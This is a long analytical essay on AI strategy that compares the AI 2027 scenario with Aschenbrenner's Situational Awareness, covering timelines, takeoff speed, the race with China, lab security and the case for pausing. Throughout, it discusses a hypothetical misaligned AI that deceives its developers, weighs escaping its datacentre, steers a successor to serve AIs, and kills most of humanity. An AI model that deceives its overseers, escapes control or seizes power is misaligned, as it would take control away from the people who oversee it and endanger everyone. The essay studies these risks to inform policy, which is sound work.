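Filan asks why the AI, superintelligent by December 2027, waits until mid-2030 to kill almost everyone. Lifland replies that the team doesn't feel strongly about the exact date. The AI wants to be sure that its robots and factories can keep running without people, and it loses very little by waiting. Moving the killing to 2028 or 2035 would not change the committee's decision in October 2027.

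The date when people lose the ability to intervene does matter. In the story, December 2027 is probably the last month when they have a plausible chance of keeping control, because the AI's successor, Agent-5, is by then becoming a trusted adviser to most senior officials. If humans could have switched it off at any time until 2030, the October vote would have been the first of many chances to correct the mistake. The wait until 2030 can also mislead a reader about urgency. The years 2028 and 2029 look wonderful in the story, with cures for most diseases and an end to poverty, so anyone expecting a visible warning before the point of no return would get one far too late.

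The bioweapon is the most replaceable element. The AI releases a dozen pathogens that spread quietly and then triggers them with a chemical spray, but by then it has armies of drones it could have used instead. Whether the AI would kill everyone is a more serious question. Lifland puts the chance that misaligned AI would do so below 50%, and says many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. He argues that keeping people alive would take very little of such an AI's resources, and that it might care about them slightly.

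The numbers invented earlier to illustrate the choice between racing and slowing give a rough idea of how much the case for stopping depends on extinction. In that example, slowing was better as long as losing control was more than half as bad as extinction. Suppose misaligned AI kills everyone in 40% of cases and otherwise keeps humanity alive but powerless, and let d be how bad that second outcome is on a scale where extinction is 1. The average badness of losing control is then 0.4 + 0.6d, which is above 0.5 whenever d is more than about 0.17. A rival's victory counted as 0.5 in the example, so only someone who thought permanent rule by a misaligned AI was less than a third as bad as a Chinese victory would switch to racing. Other numbers would move the threshold, but replacing certain extinction with a 40% chance of it is unlikely to change many people's conclusions.

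In their final deal, in 2029, the United States and China agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve both nations. Both countries' AIs are misaligned, so Consensus-1 serves the AIs instead. Without this deal, the two AIs might have fought or one might have absorbed the other, but the committee's position two years earlier would have been the same.

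The scene shows only that a treaty negotiated by misaligned superintelligences would be worthless, not that any treaty with China would be. A much less dramatic passage about diplomacy has more influence on the vote. In August 2027, Chinese overtures about an arms control treaty "lead nowhere", and American officials would rather increase their lead. If those talks had succeeded, OpenBrain could have stopped in October without giving DeepCent an advantage. The two-month gap is frightening largely because the talks failed, but AI 2027 gives no forecast of their outcome comparable to its forecasts of computing power or takeoff.

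Alexander reaches a similar verdict on another contested element in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025). The AI 2027 team debated whether to give its AIs superhuman powers of persuasion and weakly predicted that this is possible. He thinks persuasion speeds things up, but the scenario is "overdetermined enough" that not much changes if it is impossible. That seems right for the race ending, where the AI is already running the research and will soon be running the factories. However, he calls the way AIs communicate "pivotal", because researchers can monitor AIs that talk to each other in English.

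Agent-4's decision to stay in its datacentre is easier to overlook, but it matters because a vote to stop using a model achieves much less if copies are already running elsewhere. *AI 2027* acknowledges in a footnote that a misaligned AI might try to escape, for instance because it doubted that it could make its successor loyal. Lifland thinks staying is usually the better strategy, because the leading companies control most of the world's AI chips and an AI they trust can eventually influence governments as well. If he is wrong, the advice to stop using the model also needs a plan for finding its copies.

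### The assumptions about speed

Steve Newman's *When Decades Become Days* takes the scenario apart in another way. Newman looks for its "active ingredients", the assumptions that have to hold for superintelligence to arrive so soon, and finds four, to which he adds a fifth:

- AI must speed up its own development enormously. The multiplier reaches about 2,500 by the time superintelligence arrives. Newman shows how this might be possible in principle: AI could choose experiments ten times better, learn five times more from each, avoid the bugs that waste half of them, and run each with a 25th of the computing power.
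- AI must become well-rounded. Today's systems are brilliant at some tasks and poor at others, and the judgment they learn from large coding projects would have to carry over to other work.
- Nearly all of this must happen inside the laboratory. Newman contrasts it with Waymo's self-driving cars, whose developers found out only from real use that idle cars crowded into a San Francisco car park would honk at each other all night.
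- People must build the first superhuman coder without dramatic help from AI. The forecast has such a system speeding up progress fivefold, and Newman argues that automating 80% of an engineer's work would not come close to achieving this, because progress also depends on chips and data.
- No unexpected obstacle can hold things up for longer than the forecast allows.

Newman's five assumptions cover the first two premises of the argument well but have almost nothing to do with the other four. Geopolitics comes up only as something that might disrupt development. Someone could accept all five assumptions and have no idea how the committee should vote, because none of them concerns whether Agent-4 is loyal or how far behind DeepCent is. Newman set out to explain the short timeline, so this is not a criticism. But much of the public argument about the scenario has been about its speed, which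 Lifland partly blames on the title. Even if critics show that the scenario moves too fast, the October dilemma may still arise later.

How much of the dilemma remains depends on which assumption fails. The committee meets when the multiplier is around 50, so it would still face the decision if a multiplier of 2,500 were impossible, although Agent-4's successors might be less dangerous. An AI that was very good at AI research but very bad at business strategy could still build a disloyal successor. However, if AI can't improve without years of use in the outside world, the committee would face a different choice as well as a later one, because progress would be slower, more people would see what was happening, and a two-month lead would be worth less.

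The assumption of a fast takeoff can also be load-bearing for advice unrelated to racing China. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander expects a takeoff this fast to leave no time for grassroots campaigns or safety legislation, so the outcome would depend on a company's leaders, its alignment team and how loudly its other employees complain. He therefore opposes campaigns urging safety-minded people to quit AI companies and wonders whether more of them should join, though he warns readers to check this with experts before acting. If takeoff lasted ten years instead of one, legislators would have time to act, and he would lose much of his reason for wanting safety-minded people inside the companies.

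## The argument inside Situational Awareness

Aschenbrenner also expects takeoff to be too fast for ordinary legislation, but he concludes that the government should take charge of building AGI. He gets there through a chain of claims:

1. The effective computing power behind the best AI models grows about 100,000-fold between 2023 and the end of 2027, which is enough to produce AGI.
2. AGI automates AI research and fits a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.
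3. This produces superintelligence by about 2030.
4. Whoever has superintelligence first can overpower everyone else.
5. China can compete for it, by building faster and by stealing American research.
6. The United States therefore needs secrecy, an industrial mobilisation and a government project.

Aschenbrenner (2024) writes that each essay in *Situational Awareness* is "meant to stand on its own". Some of his recommendations can also stand alone because they need only one or two of these claims, but others fail if any of the claims is false.

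### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner sets out his forecast in the first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*. He measures progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and extends two trends. The computing power that companies use to train leading models has grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. Better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for a given result at about the same rate. Multiplying these two gains gives the growth in "effective compute", which is about tenfold a year.

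OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, with 3,000 to 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-2 in 2019. Aschenbrenner adds one or two orders of magnitude for better algorithms, for a total increase of 4.5 to 6. He compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He expects another 3 to 6 orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, with a best guess of 5, and reasons that a second jump of this size could take AI from the level of a smart high-school student to that of an expert.

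Aschenbrenner's best guess of five orders of magnitude is slightly higher than his trends imply, since four years of tenfold growth gives only four. The fifth requires a training cluster costing over $100 billion by 2027. He considers that plausible, but thinks a cluster costing tens of billions is very likely. Without the larger cluster, growth of tenfold a year would still reach the fifth order of magnitude only about a year later.

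Predicting ability from effective compute is harder. The trends don't show how much compute an AI needs to do an expert's job, so Aschenbrenner relies on the comparison with schoolchildren, though he admits that such comparisons are flawed. He also relies on "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it tools or letting it reason step by step. In 2024, models could think coherently for the equivalent of a few minutes, and he expected them to manage months. His forecast of AGI by 2027 depends on unhobbling to turn a chatbot into something like a remote employee, but he can't firmly quantify its effect.

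If AGI needs one more order of magnitude of effective compute than Aschenbrenner thinks, it arrives a year or so late and his advice hardly changes. A larger error matters much more, because he expects the current growth to run out. Companies can't go on multiplying their spending once a single cluster costs a trillion dollars, and most of the easy gains in chip design will be gone. He therefore expects AGI either within five to ten years or possibly much later. If it comes much later, the United States would have no reason to start a crash programme now, and would spend a great deal of money for little if it did.

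### Automating AI research

In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimates how many automated researchers companies could run in 2027. He assumes tens of millions of AI chips. Based on OpenAI's 2024 prices, those chips could produce about a trillion tokens (fragments of words) an hour. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, that equals the thinking of nearly 200 million people. Reserving half the chips for experiments leaves enough for about 100 million automated researchers, compared with the few hundred human researchers at a leading laboratory in 2024.

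Aschenbrenner assumes that a huge increase in researchers would make research ten times faster, not a million times, because experiments also need computing power. Algorithms normally improve by half an order of magnitude a year. At ten times that pace, they would improve by five orders of magnitude a year, which is as large as the jump he expects between GPT-4 and AGI.

The best counterargument Aschenbrenner has heard comes from his friend James Bradbury, who argues that tens of thousands of academics contribute little to frontier AI because they lack computing power, so adding millions of automated researchers might not help much either. Aschenbrenner replies that academics mostly worked on other problems and don't know what the companies know. This is a good reason to think academics are a poor comparison, but it doesn't establish the tenfold figure, which rests mainly on his judgment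 that better researchers would waste fewer experiments. Colleagues at AI companies agreed with him that avoiding bugs and choosing experiments well could save a factor of three to ten on most projects. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* supports the less controversial part of the argument, that companies could soon run far more automated researchers than there are human ones.

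If the speedup is only twofold, the same five orders of magnitude take five years instead of one. AI would still become extremely powerful, but legislators and diplomats would have several years to respond. Aschenbrenner accepts part of this in the chapter of Situational Awareness on the government project, where he writes that regulation "may be appropriate in worlds in which AI develops more slowly". The speed of takeoff is therefore load-bearing for his preference for a government project over regulation. Moderate delays matter little, since he makes the same recommendations for a slower schedule in which the tenfold speedup arrives in 2028 or 2029.

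### Military power and the Chinese challenge

Aschenbrenner's main evidence that a small lead could be decisive is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but Situational Awareness puts the American-led coalition's technology 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost tens of thousands of people and more than 3,000 tanks.

The comparison works only if AI greatly accelerates military research. Aschenbrenner expects a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of two or three years would equal 20 or 30 years at the old pace. If AI only doubled the pace, a three-year lead would equal six years, far less than the coalition had. American superiority would then be "highly desirable, but not strictly necessary", as he says of technologies like stealth and hypersonic missiles, and the United States would have a much weaker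 reason to accept serious risks to get ahead.

Aschenbrenner gives two reasons why China can compete. First, it can make chips that cost perhaps two or three times as much for the same performance, and make up for this by building power plants. In the decade before he wrote, China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. Second, it can steal American algorithms. Unless they are stolen, he expects these algorithms to be worth as much as a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, which would give the United States a lead he calls reasonably comfortable.

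So if American laboratories kept their secrets, much of the Chinese challenge would disappear and the United States could be more careful. The same would be true if the Chinese government never made AGI a priority, though Aschenbrenner wouldn't count on that. Security would still matter in either case, because he also worries about theft by North Korea, Iran and terrorist groups.

### The case for a government project

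Aschenbrenner imagines something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the government, the AI laboratories and the cloud companies. The army wouldn't necessarily employ AI researchers. He wants Congress to supervise the arrangement.

Aschenbrenner gives several reasons for a government project, and they don't all depend on China. One is that nobody should leave a weapon this powerful to a chief executive, who might even be able to overthrow the government. This argument would work just as well if China had no AI programme, though it does require superintelligence to be a decisive weapon. Another is that competing American companies would struggle to slow down together when safety required it. He also says security alone would justify the project, because private companies can't vet their staff or guard their buildings the way a government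 can. *Lock Down the Labs* quotes an unnamed security expert's estimate that, even after a private crash programme, China could probably steal the model weights if it made this its top priority, and that getting the chance of theft below 10% would take more or less a government project.

*An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* disputes that AI's military importance will lead to government control. If AI is a single oracle that can do anything on command, governments will fight to lock others out. But it may be more like a general input that companies combine with their own tools and data to make thousands of different products. A government could then keep its military uses secret without controlling the whole industry. Aschenbrenner's best reply is that a rival could use a stolen automated researcher to start its own intelligence explosion, so guarding only the military products would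 be too late. This reply is strong if research speeds up tenfold, but fairly weak otherwise.

### What each recommendation needs

The table lists the weakest set of assumptions that would support each recommendation.

| Recommendation | What it needs | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic laboratory security | Models or research worth stealing | Very little |
| Security against a major state's best efforts | A fair chance of very powerful AI within several years, and a state determined to steal it | AGI being decades away |
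| Large clusters on American soil | Computing power that matters to national security, and foreign hosts who might misuse it | Computing power mattering little |
| A two-year lead over China | A serious rival, a large advantage from being first, and safety work that benefits from extra time | China falling far behind unaided, or a reliable agreement |
| A government project | Superintelligence soon, plus either state-level theft or a danger from private control | A takeoff slow enough for regulation |
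| A wartime economy | The whole chain | The failure of any link |

The recommendation for basic security depends on the fewest assumptions. Aschenbrenner would start with the practices of secretive trading firms, whose staff could give away their employers' advantage in an hour's conversation but mostly don't. Hanania, in *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant*, treats some of these suggestions as easy improvements and separates them from the wider argument about China. Companies still have some of these improvements to make, and information can leak without foreign espionage. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes two accidents at Anthropic in March 2026: a misconfigured website system revealed an unreleased model, and the company exposed the source code of its Claude Code application to the public.

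The stronger measures include isolated datacentres, constant monitoring of staff and new kinds of chip security. They are expensive and take so long to build that work has to start before there is proof of AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* notes that lead times for the essential infrastructure run to years. According to *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a task force of about 40 people from across the industry is working to give American laboratories the option of the highest security level within three years. Such an option is a sensible goal because it removes most of the delay without requiring the full cost in advance.

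One serious argument against better security is that it may increase the incentive to race. Jordan points out in *Peter Jordan's Quick Takes* that if anyone could steal any model, nobody would gain much by paying to train one, whereas if theft were impossible, the first company or country to reach AGI could dominate the rest. But companies have kept investing heavily despite imperfect security, so leaks at the present level evidently don't deter them, though these leaks do let less careful people use the results. Jordan's point counts more against the idea that perfect security would be enough by itself than against better security.

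### Spending a lead on safety

The six-month safety delay Aschenbrenner has in mind would cut a 24-month lead to 18 months. A country only two months ahead would end up four months behind. However, a lead improves safety only if other conditions also hold.

The argument assumes that a lead would give enough extra time to solve alignment, which Aschenbrenner describes as unsolved but solvable. If solving it took five years, no lead he considers realistic would be long enough.

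Whoever holds the lead also has to be willing to give up some of it by slowing down to work on safety. An American company two years ahead of China may be only a month ahead of an American rival, which is one of Aschenbrenner's reasons for wanting the laboratories to merge. A government project would remove the domestic competition, but officials might decide that a 24-month lead was safer than an 18-month one, especially if they weren't sure how far China had got.

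How the United States gains its lead also matters. If it gains a year by stopping theft, China falls further behind and American safety researchers lose no time. If it gains a year by building clusters faster, AGI arrives sooner, so safety researchers get extra time near the end but lose some earlier time. That may still be worthwhile, since research on real AGI could be much more useful than research on today's models. But the claim that a lead helps safety supports secrecy much better than it supports acceleration, and Aschenbrenner recommends both without separating them.

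In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander doubts that ordinary safety measures would shorten a lead by much, and he calls the effect of safety concerns on the race "so small that even the sign is uncertain". If so, the United States doesn't need a two-year lead before it can adopt such measures, though it would need one for something like a six-month halt.

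### The rejection of a pause and a treaty

Situational Awareness gives the idea of an indefinite pause very little space. Its closing chapter mentions calls for one alongside claims of 99% odds of doom and says "they are clearly not the way". Aschenbrenner's reason is that freedom would not survive if China got AGI first. That is a reasonable argument against the United States pausing alone, provided China is close enough to take the lead. It doesn't apply to a pause that China also observes.

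In his chapter on China, Aschenbrenner makes a better argument against a joint pause. Arms control worked in the 1980s, he says, because both superpowers kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could win by secretly building a few more. An agreement to have no weapons would be unstable, since the first country to cheat could dominate the other. If a few months' lead in AGI is decisive, a pause would be unstable for the same reason. He adds that the world has struggled even with climate treaties, which he considers much easier.

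This argument assumes that a country could cheat for months unnoticed. Aschenbrenner's own forecast makes that look difficult in one respect, because he expects the largest training cluster to cost a trillion dollars and use 100 gigawatts of power, which no government could easily hide. But he also expects enormous gains from algorithms alone, so a country might leave its datacentres where inspectors could see them and secretly use them for AI research. A treaty would have to verify what the chips were doing as well as how many there were. His objection is strongest against a treaty that only limits construction.

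The precedent he prefers is also less helpful than he suggests. He says the United States led on nuclear weapons and then used its lead to establish a nonproliferation regime. But the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, nearly two decades before the Nonproliferation Treaty, and helped negotiate it. The treaty did restrain countries without nuclear weapons, but it is poor evidence that a leader can get its main rival to give up the race, which Aschenbrenner hopes China will agree to do once it is clearly losing.

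### Objections to the date, the mobilisation and the framing

Kannegieter disputes the first steps of the argument. He argues that GPT-4 was not comparable to a smart high-school student, that language models couldn't reason, that good training data was running out, and that nobody knew how to stop models from making things up. His evidence includes that GPT-4 was at most 10% accurate on arithmetic with five-digit numbers, and that the best score on a set of abstract puzzles was 43%, while people average 84%. He also notes that Aschenbrenner uses the word "hallucination" once in 165 pages.

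Most of these examples no longer hold. Developers soon trained models to reason at length and correct their own mistakes, much as Aschenbrenner had predicted under the heading of unhobbling, and many of the weaknesses on Kannegieter's list went away. Kannegieter had claimed only that they were too hard to solve by 2027, not that they were permanent.

Kannegieter's warning about policy has held up better. He thinks leaders who believe that an existential contest will be over in three years could justify almost anything, including nationalising laboratories and excluding foreign researchers. Aschenbrenner could answer that even a modest chance of early AGI justifies preparations that take years. That seems right for security, but it is a poor defence of excluding foreign researchers, which would deprive the United States of talent whether or not AGI came early.

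Aschenbrenner says whoever runs the project will have to put the economy on a wartime footing to make hundreds of millions of AI chips. That is even harder to defend on a modest probability. The assumptions Steve Newman found behind the speed of *AI 2027* apply here too, including that AI can improve itself mostly inside the laboratory and that no unexpected obstacle causes a long delay. A government that mobilised in advance would be betting on all of them, with money and emergency powers that are difficult to take back.

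The best reply is that governments tend to start too late. Enrico Fermi waited months to get an initial grant of only $6,000 for his fission research, and his colleague Leo Szilard believed that slow officials had delayed the atomic bomb by at least a year. Aschenbrenner wants a couple of years to improve security, brief officials and set up a merged laboratory. That is a good argument for planning and for starting the slowest tasks early, but governments can do all of this in peacetime. They could delay the mobilisation itself until the tenfold speedup, or something near it, had begun to appear.

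Another objection is that the argument may help create the race it describes. If officials come to see AGI as a contest for national survival, they will probably treat Chinese research as a threat and caution as a weakness. Chinese officials can read the same essays and respond to American preparations, and their response would seem to prove the Americans right. Such a race doesn't need a close competitor. In the late 1950s, many Americans feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union when the United States was ahead. The Manhattan Project was started out of fear of a German bomb, but it continued after the Allies learned that Germany was nowhere near building one. These cases are a reason to doubt that a government AGI project would slow down once it had a comfortable lead.

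Aschenbrenner's defence is that he is only describing what will happen. He expects soaring revenues and frightening demonstrations of AI to alert both governments whatever anyone writes. This defence has merit, since no essay could have kept such valuable technology out of national politics. But governments need not see China, rather than the AI itself, as the main danger, and he was trying to influence their view. Fortune (2025) compares his aims to those of George Kennan's "Long Telegram", the 1946 dispatch that sought to alert American leaders to the Soviet threat. The objection is therefore strongest against his claim that the project is inevitable, and it hardly applies to securing model weights, which a government can do quietly and without announcing a race.

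### Where the argument departs from *AI 2027*

Aschenbrenner came close to describing the October vote in *AI 2027* ten months before it appeared. In his chapter on the government project, he imagines officials with ambiguous alignment results considering whether to delay a training run by three months. Then they learn that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He doesn't say what they should decide, only that they will need a competent chain of command. Most of his advice aims to keep them out of that position.

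Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that advice has failed, and think OpenBrain should stop even if its lead is only two months. Aschenbrenner predicts that the United States would "almost certainly" race with a lead that short, as it does in the race ending that Kokotajlo's group found most plausible. They therefore agree fairly well about what the United States would do. With a two-year lead, they would probably agree about policy as well, because slowing down would add little to China's chance of winning.

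*Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* disagree over a short lead largely because they emphasize different dangers. Aschenbrenner calls the safety risks "manageable" if they are taken seriously enough, and thinks a Chinese victory could end political freedom for a century or more. In *AI 2027*, the United States gains nothing by winning if Agent-4 is running the research, because the country will not control what it has built. Takeoff is also much faster in *AI 2027*, with the multiplier already at 50 by the time of the vote, while Aschenbrenner argues for about 10. The faster pace makes it more dangerous to continue, but it also means that stopping would give up more progress.

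The other difference is over when to make a deal with China. Aschenbrenner would wait until America has effectively won, whereas Plan A proposes a deal while both countries still have something to lose by racing. Aschenbrenner's order makes sense if a two-year lead is achievable and six months of it are enough to make superintelligence safe. If alignment needs five years, he can't get that time from a lead, and he would have to reconsider the treaty he dismissed.

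## What the arrival date does to the recommendations

Whether anyone gets five years to work on alignment depends partly on when AGI arrives. The *AI 2027* team has moved its forecasts by several years since publication, first later and then earlier, and has favoured slowing down throughout. This suggests the date mainly affects how urgent the recommendations are. It can also affect what they should be, because some actions take years to prepare, and governments, alignment research and the Chinese chip industry may look very different in 2035.

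### Milestones, modes and medians

The AI Futures Project forecasts several milestones that are easy to confuse. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. AGI is a later milestone, and the project's strict standard for it requires an AI to be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

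The most likely year for AGI can also be earlier than the median, because AGI can't arrive in the past but could be decades away. Suppose someone gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 and 2029 a 15% chance each, and every later year less. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance that AGI has arrived reaches 50% only at the end of 2029. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes the *Guardian* and other newspapers for comparing the scenario's most likely year, 2027, with newer estimates based on medians. This made the revision look larger than it was, since Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to 2030.

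| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (first draft) | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The April 2026 figures are approximate because they are the January figures minus a reported shift of about a year and a half. In the same update, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mostly because coding agents had improved faster than the two forecasters expected. A reader summarising the August 2026 forecasts on the AI Futures Project's blog gives Kokotajlo's AGI median as November 2028. Lifland's interview with AXRP came out that August, but he gave it before Plan A appeared in July, so his forecasts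 there may be older than the publication date suggests.

The largest revision came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. By then, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They give AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Their main reason is an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, largely because of AI. They calculate that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of the pace in *AI 2027* on this measure.

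In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. People who expect AGI much later usually doubt the next step, from automated AI research to expert ability in every field, because it may require data that AI companies can't easily collect. This is a good objection to the AGI forecast, but it matters less for the October vote, which requires only that AI be better than people at AI research.

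The median arrival date is the wrong deadline for most preparations. A government that finishes securing its laboratories on that date has an even chance of being too late. If the work takes two years, a 20% chance of AGI within two years may be reason enough to start now, and moving the median from 2030 to 2033 would make little difference to that decision.

### titotal's critique of the timeline model

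In mid-2025, a pseudonymous blogger called titotal published a long critique of the model behind the original forecasts. One version of that model extrapolated the length of the coding tasks that AI could complete, measured by how long people take to do them. It gave considerable weight to a curve on which each doubling of that length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months, all the doublings together, even infinitely many, take only

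D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = D / (1 − 0.9) = 10D.

With a first doubling of four and a half months, the curve reaches tasks of infinite length in under four years. titotal argued that the evidence for this curve was thin and that its shape produced an early date almost regardless of how capable AI was at the start. titotal also pointed out that a graph the team had shared on social media did not match the model's typical output.

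Lifland agreed about the graph and dropped one of the team's arguments for the accelerating curve. He also accepted that the team perhaps shouldn't have used a benchmark of AI research tasks in the other version of the model. But he defended some of the guesswork, saying for example that estimating a benchmark's maximum score was better than not fitting a curve at all. His median forecast for AGI's arrival moved from 2031 to 2033 that July, partly because of corrections to the model.

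In December, the AI Futures Project replaced the model with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did, largely because it assumed less help from AI before that point. By August 2026, the project listed disagreement over the curve's shape among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from task length, and had added methods based on programmers' productivity and on revenue. titotal was therefore right about an important part of the model.

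The new model then erred in the other direction. Even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings, it gave less than a 4% chance that progress would be sped up by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. Since the forecasts erred in both directions within 18 months, a strategy that works only if AGI arrives in a particular year looks unwise. But neither error has much bearing on whether OpenBrain should stop using an AI that may be deceiving it.

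### What the graded predictions confirm

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the measurable predictions in *AI 2027* with what happened. Overall, progress was roughly 65% as fast as predicted, or between 58% and 66% depending on how the team averaged the categories. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, but the team thought this gave too much weight to computing power, the subject of seven of them.

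AI's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical 2027 run of the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the graph that titotal had criticised. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

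At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 rather than happen in 2027. The team moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to account for slower growth in computing power and research staff. It repeated the comparison in August 2026 and put the pace at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's.

This is a respectable record and better evidence than the plausibility of the story, but it only partly supports the forecast of AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about AGI, because they disagree about how well benchmarks measure progress towards it. It gives Lifland and Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, as an example.

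A few of the qualitative results matter more to the strategic argument than the average pace does. The leading American companies were zero to two months apart, much closer than in the scenario. Chinese models were about seven months behind, close to the six months predicted for mid-2026. But China had apparently not combined its AI companies' efforts into a single national push, although it does at that point in the story. Anthropic and OpenAI had also not reached OpenBrain's level of security in *AI 2027*, which makes the theft of a model more plausible.

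The grading has hardly covered the assumptions that make the October vote so difficult. In the scenario, no AI plots against its developers until September 2027, and the talks with China fail only a month earlier. The nearly correct revenue forecast is some evidence about demand for AI, but very little about whether a two-month delay would make Agent-4's successor safe.

### What more time would change

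If AGI arrives later, researchers have more time to work on alignment, which can strengthen or weaken the case for slowing down. In the earlier example, the developer should slow down rather than race if doing so reduces expected loss by more than 0.10. Suppose AGI arrives in 2035, after research has cut the chance of losing control to 8% under racing and 4% under slowing. Slowing then reduces expected loss by only 0.04, so the developer should race.

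Now suppose AGI arrives in 2027, when researchers know so little that a two-month delay cuts the chance only from 70% to 65%. That reduction is still too small to justify the developer giving up its lead. The developer has strong reason to want a delay of several years, but it can't get one unless its rivals slow down too. With these invented numbers, the early date weakens the case for a short delay by one company and strengthens the case for a long delay by all of them.

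Extra years also help only if people use them well. When a reader of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* asked how the chance of catastrophe had changed, one of the forecasters replied that the good and bad news roughly cancelled out. Researchers had made steady progress on understanding the inner workings of AI systems, but AGI was going to be built "in more haste, by less competent people" than the forecaster had expected in 2022. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. He wants a pause to last until alignment and security are in a much better state, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

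The United States and China can't have a fully verified treaty in time if AGI arrives before they develop the monitoring tools and set up an institution that both trust. They could still pause first and build the tools during the pause. Lifland and colleagues now recommend an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. An early pause would be easier to cheat on because it would have to start with whatever monitoring already existed.

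The arrival date can also reverse the implications of poor security. The industry task force's three-year target for the highest level of security is too late if AI surpasses human researchers in 2027. Lifland and colleagues warn that China could then probably steal the method for training such a system, and perhaps the model itself. With several years to prepare, the risk of theft is a reason to improve security, but with only one year it becomes a reason to delay building the system.

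An early date also means that the current American president, whose term ends in January 2029, makes the decisions. Kokotajlo's August median fell in the month of the next presidential election. His January 2026 median would have left the decision to the next president, and Lifland's to the winner of the 2032 election. This affects Aschenbrenner's advice at least as much as Plan A. Someone who would trust one president with a government-run superintelligence project, but not that president's successor, should support the project if the date falls in the first president's term and oppose it if it falls in the successor's. Because nobody knows who will win, it is impossible to say in advance whether a later date would strengthen or weaken the case for either proposal.

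China's chip supply is one reason a later arrival may not be safer. If AGI arrives in 2027, Chinese factories that are still under construction will make little difference. By the mid-2030s, China may be able to make advanced chips in large numbers without foreign equipment. *AI 2027* gives China about 12% of the world's AI computing power, an estimate the AI Futures Project still considered reasonable in August 2026. If China had caught up by 2035, OpenBrain would lack the advantage in computing power that saves it in the slowdown ending.

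A later date would weaken any strategy that depends on the United States staying ahead. That is a reason to negotiate while it still has an advantage to trade, but someone who thinks alignment is easy could take it as a reason to hurry while the advantage lasts. Both recommendations rely on the same forecast of Chinese chip production and differ because of beliefs about alignment.

### The same advice on different timelines

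Kokotajlo's group has recommended slowing down under several different timelines. In April 2025, when Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, they preferred the slowdown branch. Both medians then moved several years later and partway back before Plan A appeared in July 2026. Axios describes it as slowing research, forcing more transparency from AI companies and spreading power across more companies and countries. In August, the group published tentative proposals for regulating the pace of American development. By November, it was calling a pause or a substantial slowing of the leading companies "incredibly urgent".

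The revisions have changed how soon the group wants action, but not its preference for slowing down. This is some evidence that the date doesn't determine the direction of its advice, though people can also keep a policy for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Aschenbrenner's preference for racing on much the same timeline is better evidence, because it shows that the same date is compatible with opposite strategies.

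A difference between forecasts matters for action when it determines whether there is time to do something useful. In a comment under *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland says that if Kokotajlo's median were one day away and his own were ten days away, the two forecasts would have very similar implications despite the tenfold difference. He also thinks that a year's difference matters more when AGI is close than when it is a decade off. That seems right in general, except for actions that take many years. If a verification system takes eight years to build, it matters whether AGI is seven years away or nine.

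The group has not tested a very distant date in any of its revisions since publication. Lifland's median estimate was 2060 as recently as 2021. If he had been right, an immediate pause would probably be a mistake, because it would delay the benefits of AI while researchers still had few AGI-like systems to study. It would make more sense to fund alignment research and develop ways to verify a future agreement, and governments could wait until much later to choose between racing and slowing.

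## Takeoff speed and the size of the lead

How much a lead of a few months matters depends on the assumed takeoff speed. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, whose committee has to choose within weeks between racing and slowing. A two-month lead would hardly matter in most industries, but it dominates the committee's debate because research is moving so fast that two months could bring years of ordinary progress. If AGI is decades away, governments have plenty of time to make the same choice.

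### What the progress multiplier measures

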